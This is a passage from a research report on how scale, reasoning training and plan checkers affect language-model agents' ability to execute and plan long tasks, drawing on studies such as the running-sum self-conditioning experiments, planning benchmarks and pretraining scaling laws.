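A falling hazard rate can result from differences in difficulty among tasks of equal length, so it doesn't prove that agents correct themselves. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of a collection of tasks and 8 hours on the other half. Its hazard rate is constant on every task, but its 50% horizon on the whole collection is about 90 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. Most of the successes on long tasks come from the easier half, so the average failure rate appears to fall as tasks get longer.

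METR's results contain this kind of variation. GPT-5 always completed some tasks close to its 50% horizon and always failed others. Ord had noted in a footnote to his first paper that each task could have a constant hazard rate even if the average did not show one.

The human results are ambiguous in the same way. People in METR's data succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard rate predicts 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25% for this prediction, which understates the difference.) The people may have been fixing earlier mistakes, or the results may combine very able people with less able ones.

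METR's data can't separate these explanations, because the hazard rate comes from comparing success on tasks of different lengths, not from recording when an agent goes wrong. Researchers need a task where they can check every step to see when that happens.

### The running-sum experiment

In a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that tests execution without requiring planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it receives one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and writes the new total. If the first two words are "apple" (40) and "chair" (−15), the correct answers are 40 and 25. The words serve as the plan, and the dictionary supplies the knowledge.

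The experiment tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. The models had to answer directly, without written reasoning. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but their chance of having made no mistakes fell quickly over later turns. Even for Qwen3-32B, the best of them, that chance fell below 50% within 15 turns, which implies an average accuracy of at most about 95.5% per turn. With a constant accuracy of 99%, the fall would have taken 69 turns.

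Larger models lasted longer in both families, and the gains showed no sign of diminishing. Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family. Larger models also normally take more training compute, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of parameters from that of compute. But it does rule out the common explanation that size helps because larger models have more knowledge. Every model was given the same dictionary, and models were much more accurate when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them.

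One possible explanation is that a large model contains several internal circuits for the same operation, and their errors partly cancel. Sinha and colleagues tried to imitate this by sampling many answers from Gemma3-12B and taking a majority vote. This helped only slightly, and the model remained less reliable than a larger one.

### What happens after a mistake

The models' accuracy per turn also declined as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn against the model's previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong. For example, if a model wrote 41 instead of 40 and then correctly subtracted 15 to get 26, the second turn counted as correct.

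Accuracy might decline because the text grows longer or because it contains mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones with a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

When the artificial history was entirely correct, larger models were more accurate at turn 100. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect. So scale largely solved the problem of length, at least up to 100 turns. But adding errors to the history made all of these models less accurate, and accuracy fell further as errors increased. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and in their comparison larger models were more susceptible to it.

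A likely reason is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the most plausible way, and after a page of incorrect sums, the most plausible continuation may be another incorrect sum. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from the preceding text, which helps when a user supplies good examples but hurts when the pattern is the model's own mistakes.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also found that an error at one step raises the chance of an error at the next. Its formula for the error rate includes a term that grows with the number of steps already taken, though this term had only a modest effect over the 60 steps measured.

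In these experiments the failure rate rises during a task, while in Ord's revised analysis it falls. Both results can be right because METR's agents can run tests and repair their work. METR's collection also mixes easy and hard tasks, which would make the average rate fall even if the rate rose within each run.

Qwen3 models trained with RL to reason before answering did not have this problem in the running-sum task. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking an ordinary model to write out its steps did not have this effect. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. RL may direct a model towards succeeding at the task rather than continuing a pattern, or the reasoning models may have ignored their earlier answers, since their written reasoning did not refer back to them.

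Another result supports the second explanation. Models without written reasoning also improved when the software showed them only the last few turns, which hid many of their old mistakes. This works for a running sum because the latest total contains everything the model needs, but an agent moving a company's billing records cannot safely forget what it did on the first day. Asking models to check their earlier totals at every turn gave mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

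### How far written reasoning extended the task

Sinha and colleagues then gave models many words at once and measured how many they could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion, handled no more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3 of the same size, handled more than 100. On this measure, training a model to reason made far more difference than adding 300 billion parameters.

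The best results in 2025 were:

| Model | Words added up in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

These models are now more than a year old, but their scores show how the formula works at high accuracy. With a constant error rate, 2,176 steps at 80% implies an accuracy of about 99.990% per step, and 432 steps implies about 99.948%. A difference of roughly 0.04 percentage points per step made GPT-5's task five times as long. The scores can't be used to judge the effect of size, because the companies had not published the models' parameter counts, and the models also differ in their training and in how much they reason.

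### Do reasoning models still repeat mistakes?

Research from 2026 suggests that written reasoning is a less effective remedy outside the running-sum task. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. In some runs, the models also saw one or two wrong solutions to the same problem and were told to check each before answering. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 13 of the harder problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

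| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94 | 90 | 92 |
| GPT-5 | 88 | 82 | 83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67 | 55 | 40 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52 | 19 | 21 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55 | 31 | 31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46 | 20 | 11 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that scale does not substantially reduce the effect, but their results differ between model families. After one wrong solution, GPT-OSS-120B lost 12 percentage points, while the smaller GPT-OSS model lost 33. The two Qwen3 models lost 24 and 25 points. The strongest models lost little, and on some other problem sets they lost nothing.

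Even explicitly telling the models that the earlier solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy. In an arithmetic puzzle with a clear structure, their new attempts were closer to the wrong solution than attempts they made without seeing it. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own work, its accuracy fell from round to round, while a majority vote over fresh attempts improved.

The running-sum models received a new word each turn and could ignore their old answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues' models had to examine a failed attempt at the problem they were solving, as an agent does when it debugs a program. *Pigeonholing* (2026) likewise reports that strong proprietary models lost an average of 37% of their accuracy when the conversation contained the assistant's earlier mistakes.

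Size did help in one test of small programming models. According to *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters were less likely to write a working program after seeing their own failed attempt than when they started again from scratch. At 7 billion parameters the difference had disappeared, so seeing the failed attempt no longer hurt the model's performance, but it didn't measurably help either.

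Training aimed directly at the problem can do more. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes training models to continue from the opening of a failed solution. When given the first 30% of a wrong solution to continue, two models trained this way lost 3.3 and 6.5 percentage points of accuracy, while the original model lost 12. A third model without this training lost 16.9, even though its overall accuracy was about the same as that of the trained models. However, the trained models benefited slightly less from correct openings.

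### Which part of the work fails first?

A single score for each step can hide that some parts of a task are much more fragile than others. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, again without written reasoning, on a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to increase a counter by one, copy a code, add two numbers, and recognise codes it had already seen.

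The counter never failed in 8,000 steps on either of two computers. The error rate for recognising repeated codes rose from 0.2% per step in the first half of the ledger to 1.1% in the second. The model missed some codes that had appeared 150 or 300 records earlier and wrongly reported some new codes as repeats. The 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter models made these errors less often than the 8-billion one, so the benefit of size that Sinha and colleagues found also appears in a different task.

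Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. The counter now failed in all 20 runs, while any effect on copying and adding was too small to detect. In another test, he raised one counter value by 10. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. When each message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within two steps. Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, every step after the false value would be correct because the model kept adding one, even though the ledger would be wrong to the end. A model can therefore execute each step well and still fail the task because nothing prompts it to check the number it is using.

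Exact work over long sequences is still possible. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model worked through MD5, an algorithm that converts a file into a short fingerprint, by making 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier results. One wrong bit would have made the result wrong. The paper presents this as evidence against the pessimistic reading of p^t. Under that formula, an agent needs about 99.65% accuracy per step for even a 50% chance of completing all 196 steps.

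Models also recover from some errors without help. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) gave 15 models arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Accuracy fell as the procedures grew longer, but of the ten models that regularly showed their work, seven reached the right answer despite a wrong intermediate step in 12 to 20% of cases. Under LeCun's formula, all of these cases would count as failures. The first error was most often an arithmetic mistake, but the share that came from losing track, for example by skipping a step or using the wrong number, rose from 22.5% to 36.3% as the procedures grew longer.

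### From supplied plans to real tasks

Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where an agent has many possible actions and often several correct plans. They also examined records of failed agents on three more realistic benchmarks, and judged that the failures resembled self-conditioning in 20% of cases on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household). These are rough estimates from written descriptions of each failure, without a controlled comparison.

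*When Robots Do the Chores* (2026) found that larger models were more reliable at long household tasks. Mistakes in execution caused 46% of the remaining failures, planning 28% and memory 26%. The software around the model also mattered. Models acting alone got worse over time as their errors accumulated, while agents that divided the task into parts and checked the results of their actions improved. *LEAD* (2026) argues that scale makes individual steps more accurate but does not stop errors from compounding, and that completing long tasks reliably requires dividing them into parts.

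Execution errors may also account for a smaller share of failures as tasks get longer. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) examined more than 3,100 runs in four fields by agents based on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. Planning and memory failures, including badly chosen subgoals and forgotten instructions, became dominant on longer tasks. An experiment that gives the model its plan one word at a time cannot detect planning failures.

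## Do larger models make better plans?

Newer models write far better plans than 2023 models did, and among models with the same training, larger ones usually plan better. But size helps some parts of planning much more than others, and a small model can beat a much larger one if a program checks and repairs the small model's plans.

### How researchers test planning

A planning test gives the model a start state, a goal and a list of permitted actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the changes it makes. The model writes a complete plan, and a program checks it one action at a time, rejecting it if any action breaks a rule or if the goal is unmet at the end. Researchers usually write the problem in a formal language, the Planning Domain Definition Language, so that checking a plan needs no human judgement.

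In one planning problem, blocks A and B stand on a table, and block C sits on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Each move transfers one uncovered block to the table or onto another uncovered block.

C starts on top of A, and the goal is to get A onto B and B onto C. A planner that completes either part as quickly as possible gets stuck. If it moves C to the table and A onto B, A is then on top of B, which still has to go onto C. Putting B onto C first leaves A underneath both blocks. The shortest plan is to move C to the table, B onto C, and then A onto B. The checker accepts this plan and rejects any plan that starts by moving A, because C is on top of it.

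The test removes most of the work of execution because the model doesn't move any blocks, but to write a valid plan, the model still has to track where every block is after each move. The checker doesn't distinguish a bad strategy from a good one that contains a single tracking error.

### The early failures and the puzzle dispute

Much of the early pessimism came from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues, who released the PlanBench benchmark in 2023. Its block problems had at most five blocks and needed at most 16 steps, with picking up a block and putting it down counted separately. The language models of the time could not solve them reliably, and they failed almost completely when random names replaced the meaningful ones. In a 2024 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't plan, but can help with planning if other programs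 check their work.

Reasoning models did better, but Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that these models had a similar limit. They tested the models on four puzzles, making each one steadily larger. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that point, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more.

One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a stack of disks must be moved from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing any disk on a smaller one. Models began to fail at seven or eight disks, even when the prompt contained the algorithm for solving the puzzle. Another was River Crossing, in which actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with only three pairs, a puzzle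 that takes 11 moves to solve.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) replied that the experiment had counted reasonable behaviour as failure. River Crossing can't be solved with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, yet models scored zero for not solving it. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens by Lawsen's estimate of ten per move, and some of the models could write only 64,000. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the moves, several models wrote a correct one for 15 disks, though he ran few trials.

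Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the unsolvable river-crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Output limits can't explain the remaining failures. Solving the eight-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, or only about 2,550 tokens, and the models typically made their first mistake around move 40.

A partial replication supported one side on Tower of Hanoi and the other on River Crossing. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on both puzzles. The model failed Hanoi at around eight disks, even when asked for only a few moves at a time. But it easily solved River Crossing with three pairs, and it also solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat.

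The 100-pair puzzle has a long but simple solution. One pair can ferry the other 99 across in turn, which takes 197 crossings and hardly any search. The Tower of Hanoi also requires little search, because a fixed rule determines every move. As Sinha and colleagues argued, failures on the Tower of Hanoi are better evidence about a model's ability to execute a plan than about its ability to find one.

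### How recent models score

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) compared language models with specialised planning programs, which search systematically through possible states. They wrote 360 new problems in eight fields, including stacking blocks, running an elevator and coordinating planetary rovers. Some of the block problems had hundreds of blocks. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools. In a second version of every problem, random strings replaced all the names.

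| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu won a section of the field's main competition in 2023, so the claim that language models cannot plan no longer holds for problems of this kind. Several of the models' valid plans were longer than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found a 1,729-step plan for the elevator problem.

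Memory of similar problems explains only part of this. In four of the eight fields, Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning often identified the original puzzle behind the random names. In the other four it never did, yet the model's total fell only from 141 to 134.

Language models still do worse than specialised planning programs on some tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of the 45 rover problems, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The test accepted any valid plan, however long, and the specialised programs are still far better at finding the shortest one. They also typically need only seconds on one processor core, whereas the language models need large clusters of chips.

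These results, like the scores for adding up words, don't show the effect of size alone, because the models also differ in other ways. Corrêa and colleagues think the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 probably came from training for reasoning. To measure the effect of size, researchers would need to compare models of different sizes from the same family, trained the same way.

### Three sizes of travel agent

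*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) compares Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency. Each model uses six search tools to find flights, rooms and meals, then writes an itinerary. A plan succeeds only if it passes every check, including whether it stays within budget, meets the customer's preferences and names only places that exist.

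All the models were first trained on about 1,200 successful examples, then with RL on 1,000 requests. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test trips that each model planned successfully.

| Training | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on this task | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Examples only | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 |
| RL, partial credit for each check | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
| RL, credit for passing whole groups of checks | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
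| RL, credit only for complete success | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| RL, partial credit at first, later only complete success | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 |

The larger model did better with every reward, but the size of the gain varied. Going from 3 to 7 billion parameters added 15.8 percentage points when the model received partial credit throughout, and 7.1 when the reward changed during training. With steady partial credit, each doubling added about 13 or 14 points across the whole range of model sizes. With the changing reward, the first doubling added 15 points, but later gains were only about 6 points per doubling. A researcher who had tested only the changing reward might have concluded that the benefit of size was running out.

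Training made a larger difference than size. RL raised the smallest model's score from 7% to as much as 35%, while Kimi K2.5, a far larger general-purpose model without this training, stayed below 15%. Among the untrained models, the share of individual common-sense checks passed rose from 30% for the smallest to 56% for the largest. Their overall scores did not seem to improve with size, partly because the scoring was all-or-nothing.

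The gains did not always carry over to other tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model with the best travel score averaged 36.7% on a set of factual search questions, down from 41.9% before RL. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning the model had adapted too closely to the travel task. Models rewarded for passing whole groups of checks did not show this drop.

### Which planning skills improve with size?

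A single success rate can hide a skill that isn't improving. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models, including Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 1,040 planning questions of eight kinds. A statistical analysis of the answers sorted most of the questions into two groups.

Questions in the first group concern single steps. In the blocks example, they would ask whether A can move now, or what the table looks like after C moves. The second group concerns everything that could happen later, such as whether some arrangement is possible at all, or what must be true at some point in every successful plan. (A must be uncovered at some point, for instance.)

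Ability on the first group rose strongly with model size (a coefficient of 4.34), while ability on the second barely changed (0.07). Written reasoning also helped only with the first group. With reasoning, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model correctly predicted the result of an action 76% of the time, but it correctly answered only 7% of questions about which actions could ever become possible.

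The model was better at using a list of reachable states than at producing one. Its accuracy on questions about these states rose from 57% to 70% when the prompt included a complete list. When it had to write a program to generate the list, accuracy fell to 35%, mostly because the program described the problem incorrectly or missed some states.

Huang and colleagues did not test the strongest proprietary models, so this weakness may disappear at larger sizes or with different training. A good planner also may not need to list every reachable state, since it only has to find one valid plan. The result does matter for projects in which an early choice can rule out success weeks later, because a model could judge each step well and still choose a path that can't reach the goal.

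### How far ahead do models plan before they write?

Models also do some planning without writing it down. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for this inside Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one test, the model had to continue a sentence about someone who handles financial records. To choose "an" over "a", it must already have selected "accountant".

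The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Hanna and Ameisen found patterns of internal activity that represented the coming word. These patterns helped cause the choice, since the models chose "an" less often when the patterns were switched off and more often when they were amplified.

Writing a rhyming couplet requires a longer plan, because the second line should lead naturally to its last word. The largest model found a rhyme about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme sound stored inside the larger models, the last word often changed to match, but the words before it did not lead to the new rhyme any better than the original words had. Larger models did more internal planning, but even they seldom planned far ahead.

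*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how many steps ahead models can plan without writing out their reasoning. Each model was given a map with several paths of equal length leading out from a centre, and had to name the first stop on the path to a given endpoint. Doing better than chance requires tracing the path internally. A model with 1.6 million parameters learned to do this for three steps. Qwen3-32B, which is 20,000 times as large, managed five, as did GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 managed seven when given examples in its prompt. Larger models did much better on maps with more paths, so size increased the number of paths a model could handle more than the number of steps it could plan ahead.

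*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) found that how far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. In text where grammar largely determines the next word, the paper found little sign of planning beyond that word.

These limits apply to silent planning, but an agent on a long project can write its plan down. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out each step, the models solved 20-step maps after only 20 rounds of training. An agent with shallow internal planning therefore relies more on its notes, but this doesn't limit how long its projects can be.

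### A small model with a plan checker

*GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether a larger model can replace an external checker. Its system, also called GAVEL, keeps an explicit world model, which consists of a map of rooms and objects and the preconditions and effects of nine actions such as grasping, opening and switching on. A language model writes a plan for a household robot, and GAVEL simulates it. If the plan has the robot take a potato from a closed fridge, GAVEL adds the missing steps of going to the fridge and opening it. It has the language model try again only if these preconditions and effects don't determine the correction.

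The comparison used 100 instructions based on BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of everyday household activities. Each combined two to five tasks, such as fetching an object or washing a plate. They came from a set of 500 instructions that took about 19 actions each on average. The robot was simulated and lacked the locations of some objects.

| Model | Success alone | Success with GAVEL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.4% | 75.2% |
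| Qwen3-8B | 23.6% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.6% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 38.6% | 99.4% |

The 4-billion-parameter model with GAVEL did about twice as well as Claude Sonnet 5 alone, but the conditions were very unequal. A model working alone wrote one plan, received no error messages and could not try again. It failed if its plan omitted a step such as walking across the room or closing a cupboard, or if it got any task in the instruction wrong. With about four tasks per instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol's 24.6% success rate on whole instructions corresponds to roughly 70% per task if failures are independent.

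GAVEL does part of the planning itself. A fairer comparison would be with a large model that receives error messages and can try again, as agents normally can. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of feedback only on the small models. On the full 500 instructions, error messages raised Qwen3-8B's score from 19.9% to 75.6%, and GAVEL's repairs raised it to 92.6%, so most of the gain came from feedback. With feedback alone, Qwen3-8B scored about the same as the 4-billion-parameter model with GAVEL, so GPT-5.6 Sol with feedback would probably beat that smaller model.

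The checker also needs a language model. A planner that used only the differences between the current map and the desired one succeeded on 60.2% of the instructions. It failed on all 199 that required using an appliance, because the map did not show, for example, that a dirty plate should go in the dishwasher.

### Does scale or checking matter more?

One interpretation of these results is that scale steadily improves plans. The travel study supports this most directly, because its models differed in size but had the same training. Another is that external checking provides something scale does not. This fits GPT-5.6 Sol's poor score when working on its own and the skill that stayed flat in Huang and colleagues' tests.

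GAVEL's results suggest that checking plans and using larger models mostly fix different errors. Checking removed violations of known rules, which even the large models often committed when they had only one attempt. Larger models made fewer of the errors that remained after checking. With GAVEL, the failure rate fell from 24.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model to 10.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model and below 1% for the two large models. This is evidence that larger models make better plans, but it also suggests that much of the reliability will come from the software around them, at least where someone can write the rules down.

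### From household tasks to month-long projects

The largest model had 7 billion parameters in the travel study, 14 billion in Hanna and Ameisen's analysis of internal planning, and 27 billion in Huang and colleagues' tests. The best agents are probably much larger, and gains between small models are weak evidence of how much another doubling would help them. A skill that is absent at 14 billion parameters may appear in larger models, and a gain of 13 points per doubling can't continue for long on a test with a maximum score of 100%.

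A larger difference is that all of a puzzle's rules are known in advance. In a month-long project, people often discover the constraints as they work, and the goal may change after the customer sees a first version. The planner has to decide what to find out, when to abandon a plan and how much finished work to keep. GAVEL does a little of this when it reorders household tasks after finding an object, but its goals and rules stay fixed.

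The billing project described at the start of this report shows why checking is harder there. The agent copied the records too early because it didn't know that a second program still wrote to the old database. A checker that relied on the same incomplete description of the company's systems would have approved the plan. Finding the second program is part of the planning. A larger model might be better at looking for it, but a test that lists every object and action in advance cannot measure that ability.

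## How much progress came from size and compute, and how much from better methods?

At OpenAI, which has published some of the most useful data, most of the progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from RL and written reasoning rather than better pretraining. Pretraining has improved much faster since early 2026, partly because of better methods. Compute has mattered throughout, because RL uses a lot of it and researchers need it for the experiments that lead to better methods.

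We can't tell from the rise in time horizons alone how much progress came from scale and how much from better methods. Suppose a company doubles a model's parameters, trains it on three times as much text, adds RL on programming tasks, lets it reason for ten times as long and gives it better tools for running tests, and its horizon rises from one hour to four. Unless the company also tests versions that differ in only one of these ways, nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Developers made all of these changes, most of them several times, as horizons rose from GPT-4's four minutes to about a working week.

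### From compute to loss, and from loss to tasks

The effect of compute is clearest for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* using the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model gives "chocolate" a probability of 20% after the first three words, its loss on that word is −ln(0.2), or 1.61. The model's overall loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these losses over every token in a test collection.

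As training compute C grows, the loss L falls roughly along this curve, called a scaling law:

L = E + kC^(−a)

E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate k and a from experiments. If a is 0.15, ten times as much compute removes about 29% of the avoidable loss. The next tenfold increase removes 29% of what remains, or about 21% of the original avoidable loss.

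In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues published a version, known as the Chinchilla formula, that separates the number of parameters N from the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Adding parameters shrinks only the middle term, so a company that keeps enlarging its model without adding training text will eventually gain almost nothing from the extra size.

A lower loss doesn't translate directly into the ability to complete longer tasks. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the losses of the company's models on a sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token rose from about 40% to 47%. Many tokens in a program are routine, such as closing brackets, while the success of a two-week project may depend on a few decisions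 that hardly affect the average loss.

Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out. To estimate how much that matters for long tasks, it helps to have a measure of general ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. The score predicted METR's time horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85), using this formula:

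time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × score − 4.58)

The table applies it to four OpenAI models. The losses come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Time horizon from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 1.77 | 7 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.09 | 23 minutes |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
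| o3 | 0.902 | 2.51 | 1.8 hours |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3's estimated horizon is 15 times as long. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to RL. GPT-4.5, a larger model without training for reasoning, had a horizon about three times as long as GPT-4o's. A bigger pretraining run therefore helped, but RL and reasoning helped much more.

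These horizons were converted from benchmark scores, although the figure for o3 is close to METR's measurement of two hours. They also can't separate the effect of RL from that of test-time compute, because RL trained o1 and o3 to write long chains of reasoning, which used more compute on every task. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's test text, but their scores on the company's capability index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

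### What happens when only the scale changes?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Models in the same family were trained with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. The Llama models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, also learned from the same text, so they differed almost only in size. The researchers ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the Qwen models' time horizons from benchmark scores.

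In both families, each doubling of training compute multiplied the time horizon by roughly the same factor. A single slope fitted to all the data explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for different starting levels. The trend flattened at the high end, perhaps because the largest Llama model was trained on too little text for its size. When Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to adjust for this, the share of variation explained rose to 95%.

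This is the most direct evidence that scale lengthens the tasks a model can complete when methods stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive, since it covers only two model families and still shows some sign of diminishing returns. The models also date from 2024, before companies used RL on today's scale.

### How fast do methods improve?

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes three estimates of how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. The research group Epoch AI found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, or a 2.8-fold gain each year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a gain of about threefold a year, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold. Two other estimates are 3.5-fold, from Whitfill and colleagues, and about sixfold, from Ho and colleagues.

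The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026). If efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows 15-fold, and better methods account for 41% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, they account for 53%. On these figures, compute and methods have contributed about equally.

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capability, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that this total includes RL. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was also below 10²⁶ (quoted in Willison, 2025). Both figures are upper limits, so Anthropic's training runs could still have grown several times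 over between those releases.

### How large are the best models?

Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the parameter counts of their leading models, so outsiders estimate them. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov estimated that Claude Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters for each token. (Many recent models use only part of their parameters on any one token.) He also assumed about 60 training tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion in total. At six operations per parameter per token, training would take about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, which fits Anthropic's statement. But Nesov had lowered his guess from 650 billion parameters after reading that statement, so the agreement doesn't confirm his estimate.

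Claude Mythos Preview is probably larger than the Opus models, which would explain its apparent jump in performance. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, finds it so much better than Claude Opus 4.7 that it looks like a jump above the trend. Kaplan said "most" Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Nesov thinks Mythos and the related Fable models may be exceptions.

The advantage didn't last long. Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Fable 5 in June both had a loss of 0.250. In September, Claude Opus 5.5 had a loss of 0.243, even though its base model is smaller than that of its contemporary Fable 5.2. Opus 5.5 also scored 177.4 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 169.9 for Fable 5. If Mythos Preview was ahead because of its size, better training made up the difference within five months.

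### Why did loss start to fall faster?

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Under the scaling law, steady growth in compute should make loss fall by less each year, so either compute must have grown faster or methods must have improved faster.

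gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. In a few months, it could apply two years of research and use computing power that earlier runs had left idle. The losses fit this account. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes, GPT-5.2's loss was close to GPT-4's, although OpenAI released the two models nearly three years apart.

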